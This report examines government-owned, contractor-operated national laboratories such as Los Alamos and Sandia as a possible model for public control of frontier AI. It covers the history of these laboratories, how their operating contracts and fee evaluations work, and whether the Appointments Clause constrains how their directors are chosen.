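# Government-owned, contractor-operated national laboratories as a governance model for frontier AI

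## What a contractor-operated national laboratory is and where the model came from

The federal government owns most national laboratories in the United States, but private organisations run them. The government provides the land, buildings and equipment, while a university, company or consortium employs the staff and manages the work under a long contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, whose scientists designed the first atomic bombs, has operated this way since 1943. Some people who want public control of frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable AI models, have proposed this arrangement or something close to it. If the United States took control of frontier AI development, could it own the laboratory and hire a private organisation to run it, as it does at Los Alamos?

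### The basic terms

The arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The government sets the missions and the private partner carries them out, as Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque explains in *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories are GOCO institutions, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, energy policy and a large share of federal research in the physical sciences. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department, oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

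A private party, called the operator, runs the laboratory under a management-and-operating contract. Unlike an ordinary government contract, which buys a product or a service, this contract buys the running of an entire site, and the Department of Energy reimburses the operator's costs. Such contracts go back to the Second World War, but according to the department's acquisition guide (Department of Energy, 2007), their name dates only from a 1983 memorandum from the Secretary of Energy. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court called them "a unique species of contract" and found it almost impossible to describe the relationship in the usual terms of principal and agent.

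A third term, federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), refers to the institution, not the contract. An FFRDC is a privately operated research body that has a special long-term relationship with a federal sponsor and faces limits on competing with private firms. Sixteen of the department's laboratories have this status. FFRDCs and management-and-operating contracts largely overlap, but the department has also used such a contract for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores oil and does no research, and other agencies also sponsor FFRDCs.

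### The wartime contracts

The model grew out of a shortage of scientists in government. When the Second World War began, most American scientists worked for universities or private industry (Seidel 1992, *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*). The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime federal agency, therefore contracted out its research, and the University of California was one of its large contractors before anyone had chosen a site for a bomb laboratory. The Army took over the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme, in September 1942 under General Leslie Groves.

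Groves wanted the bomb laboratory to be a military one, with the scientists commissioned as officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves had picked as director, accepted the plan but could not recruit on those terms. Two physicists he particularly wanted, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, thought a military setting unsuited to research, according to the Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos*. To resolve this, Groves and James Conant, a senior science adviser to the government, promised Oppenheimer in a letter of 25 February 1943 that the laboratory would at first be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract between the War Department and the University (Groves and Conant, 1943). Officers were to replace the civilians once the dangerous large-scale work began, no earlier than January 1944. Bacher joined with a resignation ready for the day the Army took over, but the Army never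 did.

The terms gave the University a small role. An initial letter in January 1943 provided $150,000 for seven months of investigations under Oppenheimer. The full contract, for business management and technical procurement, followed on 15 April. Robert Underhill, the secretary of the University's governing board, negotiated it without knowing the purpose of the work. Officials told him that the project would never involve more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. For security reasons, the University had no representative on the site with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's. Seidel, writing at Los Alamos half a century later, concluded that the University had operated the laboratory only nominally, supplying personnel and purchasing services without meaningfully directing the work.

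The oldest example of the model is therefore a weak example of private management. The government chose the director, the site and the goal, while the University provided a payroll and a name that scientists would accept. That contribution mattered a great deal in 1943, when good physicists were scarce and free to refuse the work.

The Army did hand over a programme at Hanford, in Washington State, where it needed reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium on an industrial scale. Universities could not build these. In October 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont that no other firm had the capacity for the job. DuPont's executives hesitated because the physics was far outside the company's experience and their own review found that regular production in 1945 was unlikely. They accepted in December, on their own conditions. The Department of Energy's history *DuPont Company* records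 that the company insisted on complete control from the start. The University of Chicago scientists who had done the underlying research had a subordinate role.

DuPont worked on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government paid all the costs plus a fee agreed in advance, in this case one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid another charge of war profiteering. The company also gave up any patents arising from the project. In return, the government indemnified it against any losses or liabilities. Accounts differ on whether DuPont received the full dollar. *How to Make a Buck*, in *Time*, reported that the government paid only years later because closing out the contract took so long. *Gilbert Church*, a page for children on Hanford's website, says DuPont received 67 cents because it finished early.

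Both operators wanted to leave when the war ended. DuPont asked for a replacement in September 1945 and left as scheduled on 31 October 1946, despite a plea from the Secretary of War. (It came back in 1950 to build and run the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, after getting full responsibility for the project and a letter from President Truman on the project's importance.) The University's president, Robert Sproul, told the governing board that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". Underhill gave notice that the contract would end in June 1947.

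The University stayed on partly because of pressure from Washington and partly because Ernest Lawrence, its most famous scientist, wanted federal money for a new particle accelerator in Berkeley. Seidel attributes the University's change of mind largely to Lawrence's wish for that money. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) describes a smoother decision, in which the University "had few scruples" about carrying on. Seidel's account is more convincing because it draws on letters and interviews of the officials who negotiated. The University continued to regard the work as a public service. According to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), it took a modest fixed payment, and the laboratory's staff remained University employees whom the federal government could not dismiss.

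### Why Congress kept the arrangement

After Congress spent much of 1946 arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, the Atomic Energy Act of that year gave control to civilians. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed, and gave the government a monopoly on producing the material for bombs. This monopoly could easily have led to a system of laboratories run by civil servants, but the Senate committee that drafted the law wanted to reconcile public ownership with private enterprise, so the Act allowed contractors to manage government-owned plants. The committee's aim was to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry".

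The Act allowed such contracts but did not require them. Dale and Moy point out that the Commission had clear authority to turn the laboratories into federal ones and decided against it, mainly because most of the scientists did not want to join the civil service or the military. They preferred universities and industry, which offered more freedom and better pay. Recruitment was thus the founders' first reason for using the model. *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, from the Department of Energy Office of Science, still gives recruitment as the original purpose, alongside winning the war.

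The other two aims were industrial skill and speed. The government had no organisation that could build and run a plutonium plant, while firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide had engineers and managers already working together. Projects could start sooner if the government paid the contractor's costs instead of demanding a fixed price. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told Congress that construction on large projects often had to start before the design was finished, so no builder could make a firm bid. The Commission explained that with a cost contract it was buying time as well as a physical asset.

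The Commission compared its relationship with the operators to an industrial company's relationship with its branch offices. It set objectives, had full access to information about performance and kept whatever powers of supervision it judged necessary. The operator was to use its own initiative in carrying out the work. Ramey, writing in *Economy in Government Contracting* in the 1960s while a member of the Commission, summed up the division as the government deciding "what" and the contractor deciding "how". By then some 135,000 people worked in the programme, only about 7,000 of them as Commission employees.

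Ramey conceded that these contracts offered no profit motive for reducing costs. He thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because an operator that gained nothing by saving money also had no reason to cut corners on safety. Ramey was a commissioner defending his own agency's practice, and his argument is incomplete. A production deadline can also lead an operator to cut corners, and cost reimbursement does not remove that pressure.

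The operating contracts continued after Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. Congress gave nuclear regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The Department of Energy replaced that administration in 1977 and took over its operating contracts. In 1999 Congress created the NNSA inside the department, again leaving the operators in place. The department interprets the decisions of 1974 and 1977 as a sign that Congress understood how much the department depended on the model. They are equally good evidence that the model would have been hard to replace, because the operators employed so much of the workforce.

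### AT&T at Sandia

The closest historical parallel to a leading AI company operating a national laboratory is the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993. Sandia began as a branch of Los Alamos that assembled bombs and made components. The University of California disliked having responsibility for ordnance work in peacetime and asked to be released from it. The Commission wanted an organisation that could handle both research and manufacturing, and AT&T had Bell Telephone Laboratories for research and Western Electric for manufacturing.

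At the Commission's request, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on 13 May 1949, describing the job as a chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest" (Truman, 1949). Four months earlier, the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T, and the government was now asking for the company's help precisely because the two were joined. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, Wilson wanted an assurance that the contract would not count against AT&T in court, and a record that the government had sought out the company and not the reverse. Justice Department officials said they saw no antitrust reason to hold the contract back.

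Wilson also insisted on taking no profit or fee. General James McCormack, who led the Commission's military work, argued for a fee so that the Commission could criticise the operation and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Fred Lack of Western Electric refused, saying that in exchange for forgoing a fee, the company should be free to operate within the broad standard of "good industrial practice". Lack prevailed, and the final contract reimbursed all costs except in cases of wilful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's controlling officers. The government also accepted liability for injury or damage to third parties, even where the operator had been negligent.

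McCormack had identified a real weakness in the no-fee arrangement, because an operator that earns no fee can lose only its reputation and the contract if it performs badly. Sandia Corporation, which Western Electric created to run the laboratory, also had little to lose. It started with $1,000 of capital, which it put into savings bonds. When a United States marshal came on legal business in 1979, staff are said to have brought out a box holding a bond that was the corporation's only asset.

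AT&T contributed management, while nearly all of the staff were Sandia's own. On the day AT&T took over, 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System. In 1987, 13 of about 8,200 did. They held senior posts, and AT&T could lend specialists from anywhere in its business when Sandia needed them.

Despite the arrangement, the antitrust suit against AT&T went ahead after a delay, and in 1956 the company signed a consent decree that placed it under strict regulation. But AT&T kept Western Electric, and Furman notes that the Defense Department became its ally in later antitrust battles. Giving up a fee therefore did not remove every private interest from the relationship. A government that depends on a company to run a vital laboratory has a reason to want that company intact, and the same would be true if the company were an AI firm facing regulators.

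AT&T announced in 1992 that it would stop running Sandia when its contract expired, and Martin Marietta, an aerospace company that became part of Lockheed Martin in 1995, took over in October 1993. AT&T, a leading technology company, had run the weapons laboratory without a fee for more than four decades, but under unusual conditions. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited a commercial nuclear weapons industry, so AT&T had no competing product to protect, and the government already owned the laboratory, whereas a frontier AI developer owns its models and sells access to them.

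The legal question is whether a private operator may choose such a laboratory's director, or whether the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint the director as a federal officer. The performance question is how well laboratories run this way have protected secrets, kept workers and the public safe and treated whistleblowers, and how well the government has held their operators to account.

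## How the operating contract works

The Los Alamos contract is a current example. The operator is Triad National Security, a company made up of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) awarded Triad the contract, published as *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, in June 2018, and Triad took over the laboratory that November. By January 2026 NNSA had amended the contract more than 230 times, often just to add money.

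### The rules behind it

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's general rulebook for buying things. Its Subpart 17.6 covers management-and-operating contracts, which only the head of an agency with authority from Congress may approve. Section 35.017 covers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Part 970 of the Department of Energy's own regulation, the DEAR, adds the special clauses on money, property, staff and departmental orders that make management-and-operating contracts unusual.

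In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR, and agencies began buying under interim text before the formal rule was ready. Section numbers here follow the Los Alamos contract, which predates the rewrite. New rules do not automatically change a signed contract. The Los Alamos contract contains a dated version of each clause, including a termination clause from 2004, and each version stays in force until the contracting officer, the federal official with power to bind the government, replaces it. The contracting officer can do this without Triad's agreement when law, regulation or policy changes. The department has kept using the model since the order, awarding a new operating contract for the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory in Virginia in March 2026.

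### Who owns the laboratory and its results

The government owns Los Alamos and the Department of Energy has custody of it, according to NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024). Under the department's standard property clause, equipment that the operator buys at government expense becomes federal property when the seller delivers it. Most records also belong to the government, but Triad, the operator, owns its purchasing files, its records on employee relations and the papers of its board.

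The government and the operator share rights to the results. The government normally has unlimited rights to use the data a laboratory produces. The operator can often claim copyright in that data, or take title to an invention and license it to companies. In either case, the government keeps a licence.

The department has begun to write separate terms for AI models. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), from the contract for the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, applies only to one round of funding under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. It defines "AI Artifact" to include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but does not give the weights to the government. Federal ownership of a laboratory therefore does not determine who owns a model that its staff and partners train there. On projects that involve proprietary material, the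 laboratory's partners must negotiate who holds which rights before work begins. They can keep some data confidential for up to five years, after which the government has unlimited rights in it. They also need federal approval to transfer non-public data or intellectual property to any organisation under the control of a country such as China or Russia. For two years after the work ends, this restriction covers organisations under any foreign control.

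Triad employs the staff, who are not civil servants. Its three parent organisations guarantee its performance, and each is liable for the whole. AT&T's Sandia Corporation, by contrast, had almost no capital behind it. Triad cannot replace any of its parents without NNSA's written approval.

A new operator takes over the old one's subcontracts, permits, leases and lawsuits, so the laboratory can keep running when the operator changes, as happened at Los Alamos in 2006 and 2018.

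### How the money moves

Congress appropriates the money, and NNSA commits it to the contract in instalments, usually towards the end of the month. The amounts vary widely. For example, NNSA added $1.89 billion on 29 May 2025 and took back $196 million a month later. By the end of January 2026, the total committed since 2018 had reached $32.1 billion. If Congress does not provide the money, NNSA generally has no duty to pay.

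Triad pays the laboratory's wages and suppliers with federal money, so it does not have to cover the bills itself and wait for repayment. Under the department's standard payment clause, the money is available through a special bank account and remains the government's until the operator spends it. The department also requires most of these operators to keep their accounts as part of its own accounting system, so federal officials can follow the spending.

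Triad may use the account only for "allowable" costs, meaning reasonable costs that relate to the work and that neither the regulations nor the contract excludes. It may not use the money to lobby Congress, and it needs approval before spending money to host a conference that will cost more than $100,000. A statute caps how much of each executive's pay the government will reimburse. Triad must pay any unallowable costs itself.

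As a result, the operator needs little capital of its own and takes little financial risk on the work. Triad supplies management for a fee. By contrast, an AI company that builds its own data centres has to raise the money and loses it if the investment fails.

### Departmental orders and the field office

The Department of Energy runs its programmes through written orders on subjects such as nuclear safety, security and construction. These orders instruct federal staff, and they bind the private company operating a laboratory only once the contracting officer adds them to a list attached to its contract. The department's standard clause first gives the operator 30 days to explain how an order would affect cost, schedule and technical work, but the officer can then add it without the operator's agreement. Triad, which operates Los Alamos, gets no extra fee for changes the government makes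 this way.

One such order, 425.1, sets out the checks required before a nuclear operation starts or restarts. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers the 2025 fiscal year, criticised Triad because operations that needed these checks had not always started on time. Ramey's division between "what" and "how" is therefore only partly true today, since the government decides more of the "how" as its orders become more detailed.

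In August 2026, after a review with laboratory leaders, the department issued revised directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, aiming to remove outdated and duplicate requirements without weakening safety or security (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*). According to Edwards, the changes build on more than 30 years of recommendations from Congress, its audit office, the National Academies and others. That long history suggests that the department finds it much easier to add requirements than to remove them.

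NNSA keeps a field office in Los Alamos to deal with the operator, Triad. The office's manager is Triad's main contact on operations and policy, and a contracting officer there administers the contract. Only a contracting officer can change a term, waive a requirement or accept work that falls short of the contract. If another federal official asks for something outside the contract, Triad must report the request in writing and not act on it until the contracting officer has issued a formal change. This protects Triad from informal demands and keeps the government from paying for unauthorised work.

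Triad must give federal overseers "complete access to facilities, information, and Contractor personnel", and NNSA alone decides how much oversight to do. Day to day, federal staff review the safety documents for nuclear buildings, comment on large subcontracts and work with Triad on security. In the 2025 fiscal year, for example, the field office and Triad cut the number of people in a special reliability programme for sensitive jobs by 20 per cent.

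The contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for 90 days. Any federal or contractor employee can tell Triad to stop an activity that poses an imminent danger.

These rights are only useful if the field office knows what is happening. It cannot watch a whole laboratory, so it depends heavily on the operator to report problems. In the same year, Triad was late in telling the office about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and some unplanned releases that were reportable to the state environment department.

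### Control over people

The contract lists "key personnel", the senior managers whom the government considers essential to the work. NNSA's *Modification No. P00195* (2025) revised the list in February 2025. The revised list began with Thomas Mason, the laboratory director, followed by the deputy directors for weapons and for science. Mason was also Triad's president, so he headed a private company while running a federal weapons laboratory.

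The operator chooses its key personnel and the government approves them. Under the department's standard clause, an operator that wants to replace one of them must give notice, explain the reasons, propose a successor and get the contracting officer's written approval. NNSA also approved the first-year cost of Triad's key personnel. Whether the government's approval of key personnel amounts to an appointment in the constitutional sense is a separate legal question.

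The contract also includes a financial penalty meant to stop an operator from winning with an impressive team and then moving its members elsewhere. If Triad removes or reassigns one of its key people without prior approval, for reasons within its control, "the Contractor shall forfeit three years of the DOE/NNSA reimbursable annual salary" for that post, along with bonuses and relocation costs. The penalty applied to the original team for the first three years and applies to each replacement for three years after they start.

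The government can also require the operator to take an employee off the work. The department's standard clause makes the operator responsible for discipline, but if the operator does not act, the contracting officer can demand the removal with the Secretary of Energy's approval. The department must consider the person incompetent, careless or insubordinate, or think that keeping them would harm its mission. The power extends to the operator's most senior manager if there are serious failures in performance. Los Alamos uses a variant of this clause, and Triad pays no forfeit when someone leaves because of it.

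The government can refuse a candidate for director or remove a director from the laboratory, but it cannot choose the replacement or dismiss anyone from the company. The operator has to propose the next candidate.

### The yearly evaluation and the fee

Triad receives a fixed fee and an award fee. It draws the fixed fee monthly from the laboratory's bank account, regardless of its evaluation score. The award fee depends on NNSA's evaluation at the end of each fiscal year (October to September).

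Each year NNSA writes a plan that sets out goals, objectives and a few specific targets. One target for 2025 was to have the plutonium facility ready to operate 24 hours a day, four days a week. NNSA tries to agree on the plan with Triad but can impose it if they disagree. It can also revise the plan during the year, except in the last 60 days. At Livermore, NNSA added new targets for the second half of the year to its *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*.

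After the year ends, NNSA collects assessments from its headquarters, its field office and the operator's own monitoring system, then gives each goal a rating and a percentage. Under the FAR, "Excellent" earns 91 to 100 per cent of the available award fee, "Very Good" 76 to 90, "Good" 51 to 75, "Satisfactory" no more than 50 and "Unsatisfactory" nothing. A federal official, acting alone, then sets the final amount, and NNSA must tell Triad the result by 15 December or pay interest. Unearned fees do not carry over to the next year.

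NNSA settled the fee for every year of the contract when it awarded it. The figures follow a simple formula. If C is the cost that the contract estimates for the year's work for the department, and s is the score as a fraction, then:

Fee = 1% of C + s × 1.275% of C

Triad also receives a fixed fee of 1 per cent of the estimated cost of work for other customers.

For the 2025 fiscal year C was $2,232 million, so the fixed fee was $22.3 million and the largest possible award fee was $28.5 million. NNSA rated Triad "Very Good" overall, with a score of 89 per cent. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are each goal's score multiplied by the money attached to it.

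| Goal | Available | Score | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9.96 | 90% | 8.96 |
| Global nuclear security | 2.85 | 93% | 2.65 |
| Science and technology | 2.85 | 98% | 2.79 |
| Mission enablement (safety, security, computing and business operations) | 4.27 | 85% | 3.63 |
| Construction and infrastructure | 4.27 | 75% | 3.20 |
| Leadership | 4.27 | 93% | 3.97 |
| Total | 28.46 | 89% | 25.20 |

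Triad thus earned about $25.2 million in award fee and lost about $3.3 million. With the fixed fee of $22.3 million and another $3.6 million for outside work, its total fee was about $51.1 million, 94 per cent of the possible $54.3 million.

The laboratory's actual funding was much larger than the estimate on which the fee was based. NNSA added about $5.25 billion to the contract over the year, including $1 billion issued a few days before the fiscal year began. Some of that money may pay for work in later years, so the total only approximates the year's budget. On that basis, the whole fee was just under 1 per cent of the budget, and the amount Triad lost because of its score was about 0.06 per cent.

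Between the 2020 and 2025 fiscal years, the money NNSA added to the contract each year rose by about 70 per cent, while the largest possible fee for the department's own work rose by 11 per cent. A bigger budget does not raise that fee, so Triad has little direct financial reason to seek one. But the fee has also become a weaker incentive relative to the amount of work it is meant to influence.

NNSA divides the award fee among several goals, so a low score on one puts only part of the fee at risk. Construction received the lowest score, because many high-priority projects were late and over budget and NNSA found "a lack of urgency" in the response. That cost Triad about $1.1 million. Safety, security, cybersecurity, finance, legal work and personnel share one goal worth $4.3 million, and a score of zero on it would have taken away only about 8 per cent of Triad's total possible fee. A separate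 clause allows the government to cut the fee much further, or withhold all of it, after a very serious safety or security failure.

High scores are normal. In the previous year Triad scored 91 per cent, and the NNSA official Robbins set its award fee at $25.4 million and its total fee at $50.4 million (*Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, 2024). The other two weapons laboratories scored slightly higher than Los Alamos in 2025, with about 91 per cent at Livermore and 92 per cent at Sandia, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Scores this close do little to distinguish a good operator from a mediocre one. Judging whether the fee changes how operators behave requires looking at the record of past failures.

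### Limits on competing with private firms

An FFRDC has access to information that ordinary contractors do not, including sensitive government data and other companies' trade secrets. In return, section 35.017 of the FAR requires it to act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC.

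A laboratory can work for other customers when private firms cannot do the job. This work cost an estimated $355 million at Los Alamos in fiscal year 2025.

The ban on bidding applies to the laboratory, and the FAR does not require agencies to extend it to the operator's parent company or the parent's other businesses. Honeywell, which owns the company that runs Sandia, can therefore still sell its products to the government. Conflict-of-interest rules cover the parents instead. At Los Alamos, Triad and its parents must follow a plan that NNSA has approved, and Triad must report any conflicts each year. For a parent that sold AI models, these rules would matter more than the ban on bidding, because the parent's commercial products could benefit from what its staff learned in the laboratory.

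### How long a contract lasts and how it ends

Triad's contract began with a four-month transition and a five-year base period. NNSA could then extend it by up to five years, one year at a time, and has now used all five options. Only NNSA could decide whether to extend the contract, so Triad could not have chosen to leave after the base period, as DuPont chose to leave Hanford in 1946. The contract cannot run for more than ten years and four months in total.

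Other contracts differ in length. Some laboratory contracts have included "award terms", extra years that the operator earns through good performance. The contract for the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, which NNSA awarded in 2024, could last until 2044.

The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* gave these details for the three weapons laboratories on 7 July 2026:

| Laboratory | Operator | Organisations behind it | End date |
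|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M | 31 October 2028 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | 30 September 2026 |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | 30 April 2027 |

The date for Livermore has passed. Two years earlier, NNSA announced a plan to keep the same operator without a competition. Under NNSA's *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition (JOFOC)* (2024), the new term would run to 30 September 2031, with an option for one more year. The department's list did not yet include the extension in July 2026, so these documents establish a plan but not a signed agreement. The missing entry is weak evidence that the plan changed, because the same list gave 30 September 2026 as the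 final date for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and eight days later Bennet (2026), in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*, reported a new five-year contract with the existing operator.

Federal law generally favours open competition but allows exceptions, including one for keeping an essential FFRDC in operation. The Department of Energy Office of Science says the department decides case by case whether to open a contract to competition. It considers how well the current operator has performed, whether a competition would improve the work or lower its cost, how disruptive a change would be and whether serious rivals would bid. At least every five years, the department must also review whether it still needs the FFRDC and whether someone else could do the work.

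Operators often stay for decades. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California since 1962, and Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State since 1965. Neither has had to compete for its contract since then.

A competition also takes time. NNSA asked for bids to run the Savannah River Site in February 2026 and received them in May. In August, while still evaluating them, NNSA (2026) extended the existing operator's contract to September 2027 to keep the workforce stable, at an estimated value of $2.3 billion.

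The government can act before a contract expires. If Triad's work falls short, NNSA can order it to redo the work for no extra fee, reduce its fee or, if Triad still does not correct the problem, terminate the contract for default. NNSA can also terminate for convenience, in which case it pays Triad's reasonable costs. The government would keep the land, buildings and equipment, but NNSA would still need another organisation ready to employ the staff and run the site.

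## Who must be appointed as a federal officer

At Los Alamos, the operator picks the laboratory's director and a federal contracting officer approves the choice. The Constitution would not allow this for an "Officer of the United States", because the Appointments Clause in Article II limits appointment power to a list that includes neither private companies nor contracting officers. The arrangement's legality therefore depends on whether the director counts as such an officer.

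### The methods of appointment

The Clause divides officers into two classes. The President nominates principal officers, such as the Secretary of Energy, and appoints them once the Senate consents. Inferior officers are those whose work a principal officer directs and supervises at some level. They go through the same process unless Congress passes a law letting the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. Most people on the federal payroll are employees rather than officers, and the Clause does not restrict who hires them.

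A department head cannot delegate the power to appoint officers to a subordinate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* as the clearest statement of this rule. Subordinates may still find and recommend candidates, as long as the department head approves the choice. In *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), the Court accepted the appointment of a clerk whom an assistant treasurer had chosen with the approval of the Secretary of the Treasury.

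These limits exist so that the public knows whom to hold responsible. Alexander Hamilton argued that the blame for a bad nomination would fall on the president "singly and absolutely".

### A continuing position

The current test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). The commission accused Raymond Lucia, who sold a retirement strategy, of misleading clients, and one of its administrative law judges fined him $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life. The commissioners, who together count as the head of a department, had let their staff choose the judges. Lucia argued that the judge was an officer and had not been validly appointed.

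The Court agreed and ordered a new hearing before someone else. It held that an officer must occupy a continuing position "established by law" and must exercise "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". (The words "established by law" raise a separate problem for laboratory directors.)

The requirement of a continuing position goes back to *United States v. Germaine* (1879), which concerned a surgeon who examined people claiming federal pensions. The surgeon worked only when the Commissioner of Pensions sent a case and earned a fee for each examination. The Court called these duties "occasional and intermittent" and held that the surgeon was not an officer. It reached the same result in *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890) for a merchant whom a customs collector picked to help revalue one importer's goods. The new valuation bound both the importer and the government, so even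 the power to make a final decision does not make someone with a one-off job an officer.

A position can be continuing without being permanent. A fixed-term position qualifies if the next holder would take over the same duties. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court treated an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigates a single matter, as an officer. For temporary positions, the executive branch relies on *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The opinion considers whether the duties would pass to a successor, how long the position is likely to last, and whether the duties are more than incidental to the government's operations.

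Continuity also decided a major recent case on the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue over fraud on the government's behalf. A district court had ruled that this violated the Appointments Clause, but in September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that ruling because such whistleblowers hold no continuing position. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The hearing had centred on how much control the executive branch keeps over the lawsuits, but Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) points out that control played almost no part in the decision. A laboratory director would find it harder to avoid the Clause on this ground, because the job continues when one director replaces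 another.

### Significant authority

The Supreme Court introduced the second requirement in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court held that people who were not officers could collect, publish and investigate information about elections, because Congress could give that work to one of its own committees. Only officers could make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide which candidates were eligible for public money or sue people who broke the law. The Court let the Commission's past actions stand.

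An official can have significant authority without the power to issue final decisions. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), a "special trial judge" of the United States Tax Court presided over a 14-week trial about $1.5 billion in allegedly unpaid tax and drafted a decision, which a regular judge adopted. The government argued that someone who could not issue the final decision was only an employee. The Supreme Court disagreed, because special trial judges took testimony, ruled on evidence and enforced their orders, all with significant discretion. In *Lucia*, it called the Commission's judges "near-carbon copies" of special trial judges.

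That resemblance allowed the Court to avoid defining "significant authority" more precisely. The lawyer appointed to argue against Lucia proposed that an officer must be able to bind the government or private parties in the officer's own name. The government preferred a looser standard, the power to bind them "on significant matters". The Court adopted neither. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have counted as an officer every federal civil official with an ongoing statutory duty, however minor. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) rejects their view, partly because the government might then have to change how it hires large parts of its workforce.

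The Office of Legal Counsel does not count building security, mail or building maintenance as significant authority. Deputy marshals can use force and the government's trial lawyers argue its cases, but the Office regards them as employees rather than officers because the legal powers belong to their superiors. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the power to award federal grants or contracts is significant authority, although the Office concluded in 2007 that the power to sign contracts for the government is.

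### Being part of the federal government

Nobody disputed that the officials in *Buckley*, *Freytag* and *Lucia* worked for the federal government, but an employee of a private company might not. In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel stated that the Appointments Clause applies only to a position that is "part of the federal government for constitutional purposes". A private body that uses federal power from outside the government is limited chiefly by the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires the body to be subordinate to a federal agency.

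Congress cannot settle the matter with a label. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had refused to display a political advertisement. The law that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. The Court held that this declaration could not free Amtrak from the First Amendment. A corporation is part of the government for that purpose if the government:

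- created it by special law to pursue governmental objectives; and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met both conditions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) recounts how the Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, another railway company. The government appointed most of Conrail's directors too, but it would lose control once Conrail paid off enough of its federal debt. Conrail's directors also had a duty to make a profit for shareholders, whereas Amtrak's charter set public goals.

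In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Court again found that Amtrak was part of the government, this time in a dispute about the separation of powers. It considered a wider set of facts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Constitution* (2017) lists as ownership and corporate structure, supervision by the political branches, statutory goals, day-to-day management and federal funding. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito questioned how Amtrak appointed its president, who was chosen by the board and also voted on it. Congress then removed the president's vote. A corporation that counts as part of the government may therefore be unable to let its board choose a powerful chief executive.

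*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) is the only one of these Supreme Court cases to apply *Lebron* to the Appointments Clause. Congress set up the board, which oversees auditors, as a private non-profit corporation. The Court treated its members as officers, and the Office of Legal Counsel takes this as confirmation that *Lebron* governs the Clause. The case is fairly weak support, because both sides had agreed that the board was part of the government and the Court simply accepted the point.

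The Office cautioned in a footnote that all three cases concerned government corporations, so *Lebron*'s exact wording "may not be appropriate in all circumstances". A laboratory operator is one of the harder entities to classify. Private and state institutions created Triad, the Los Alamos operator, but it runs a federal site with federal money under close federal supervision.

### Why ordinary contractors are not officers

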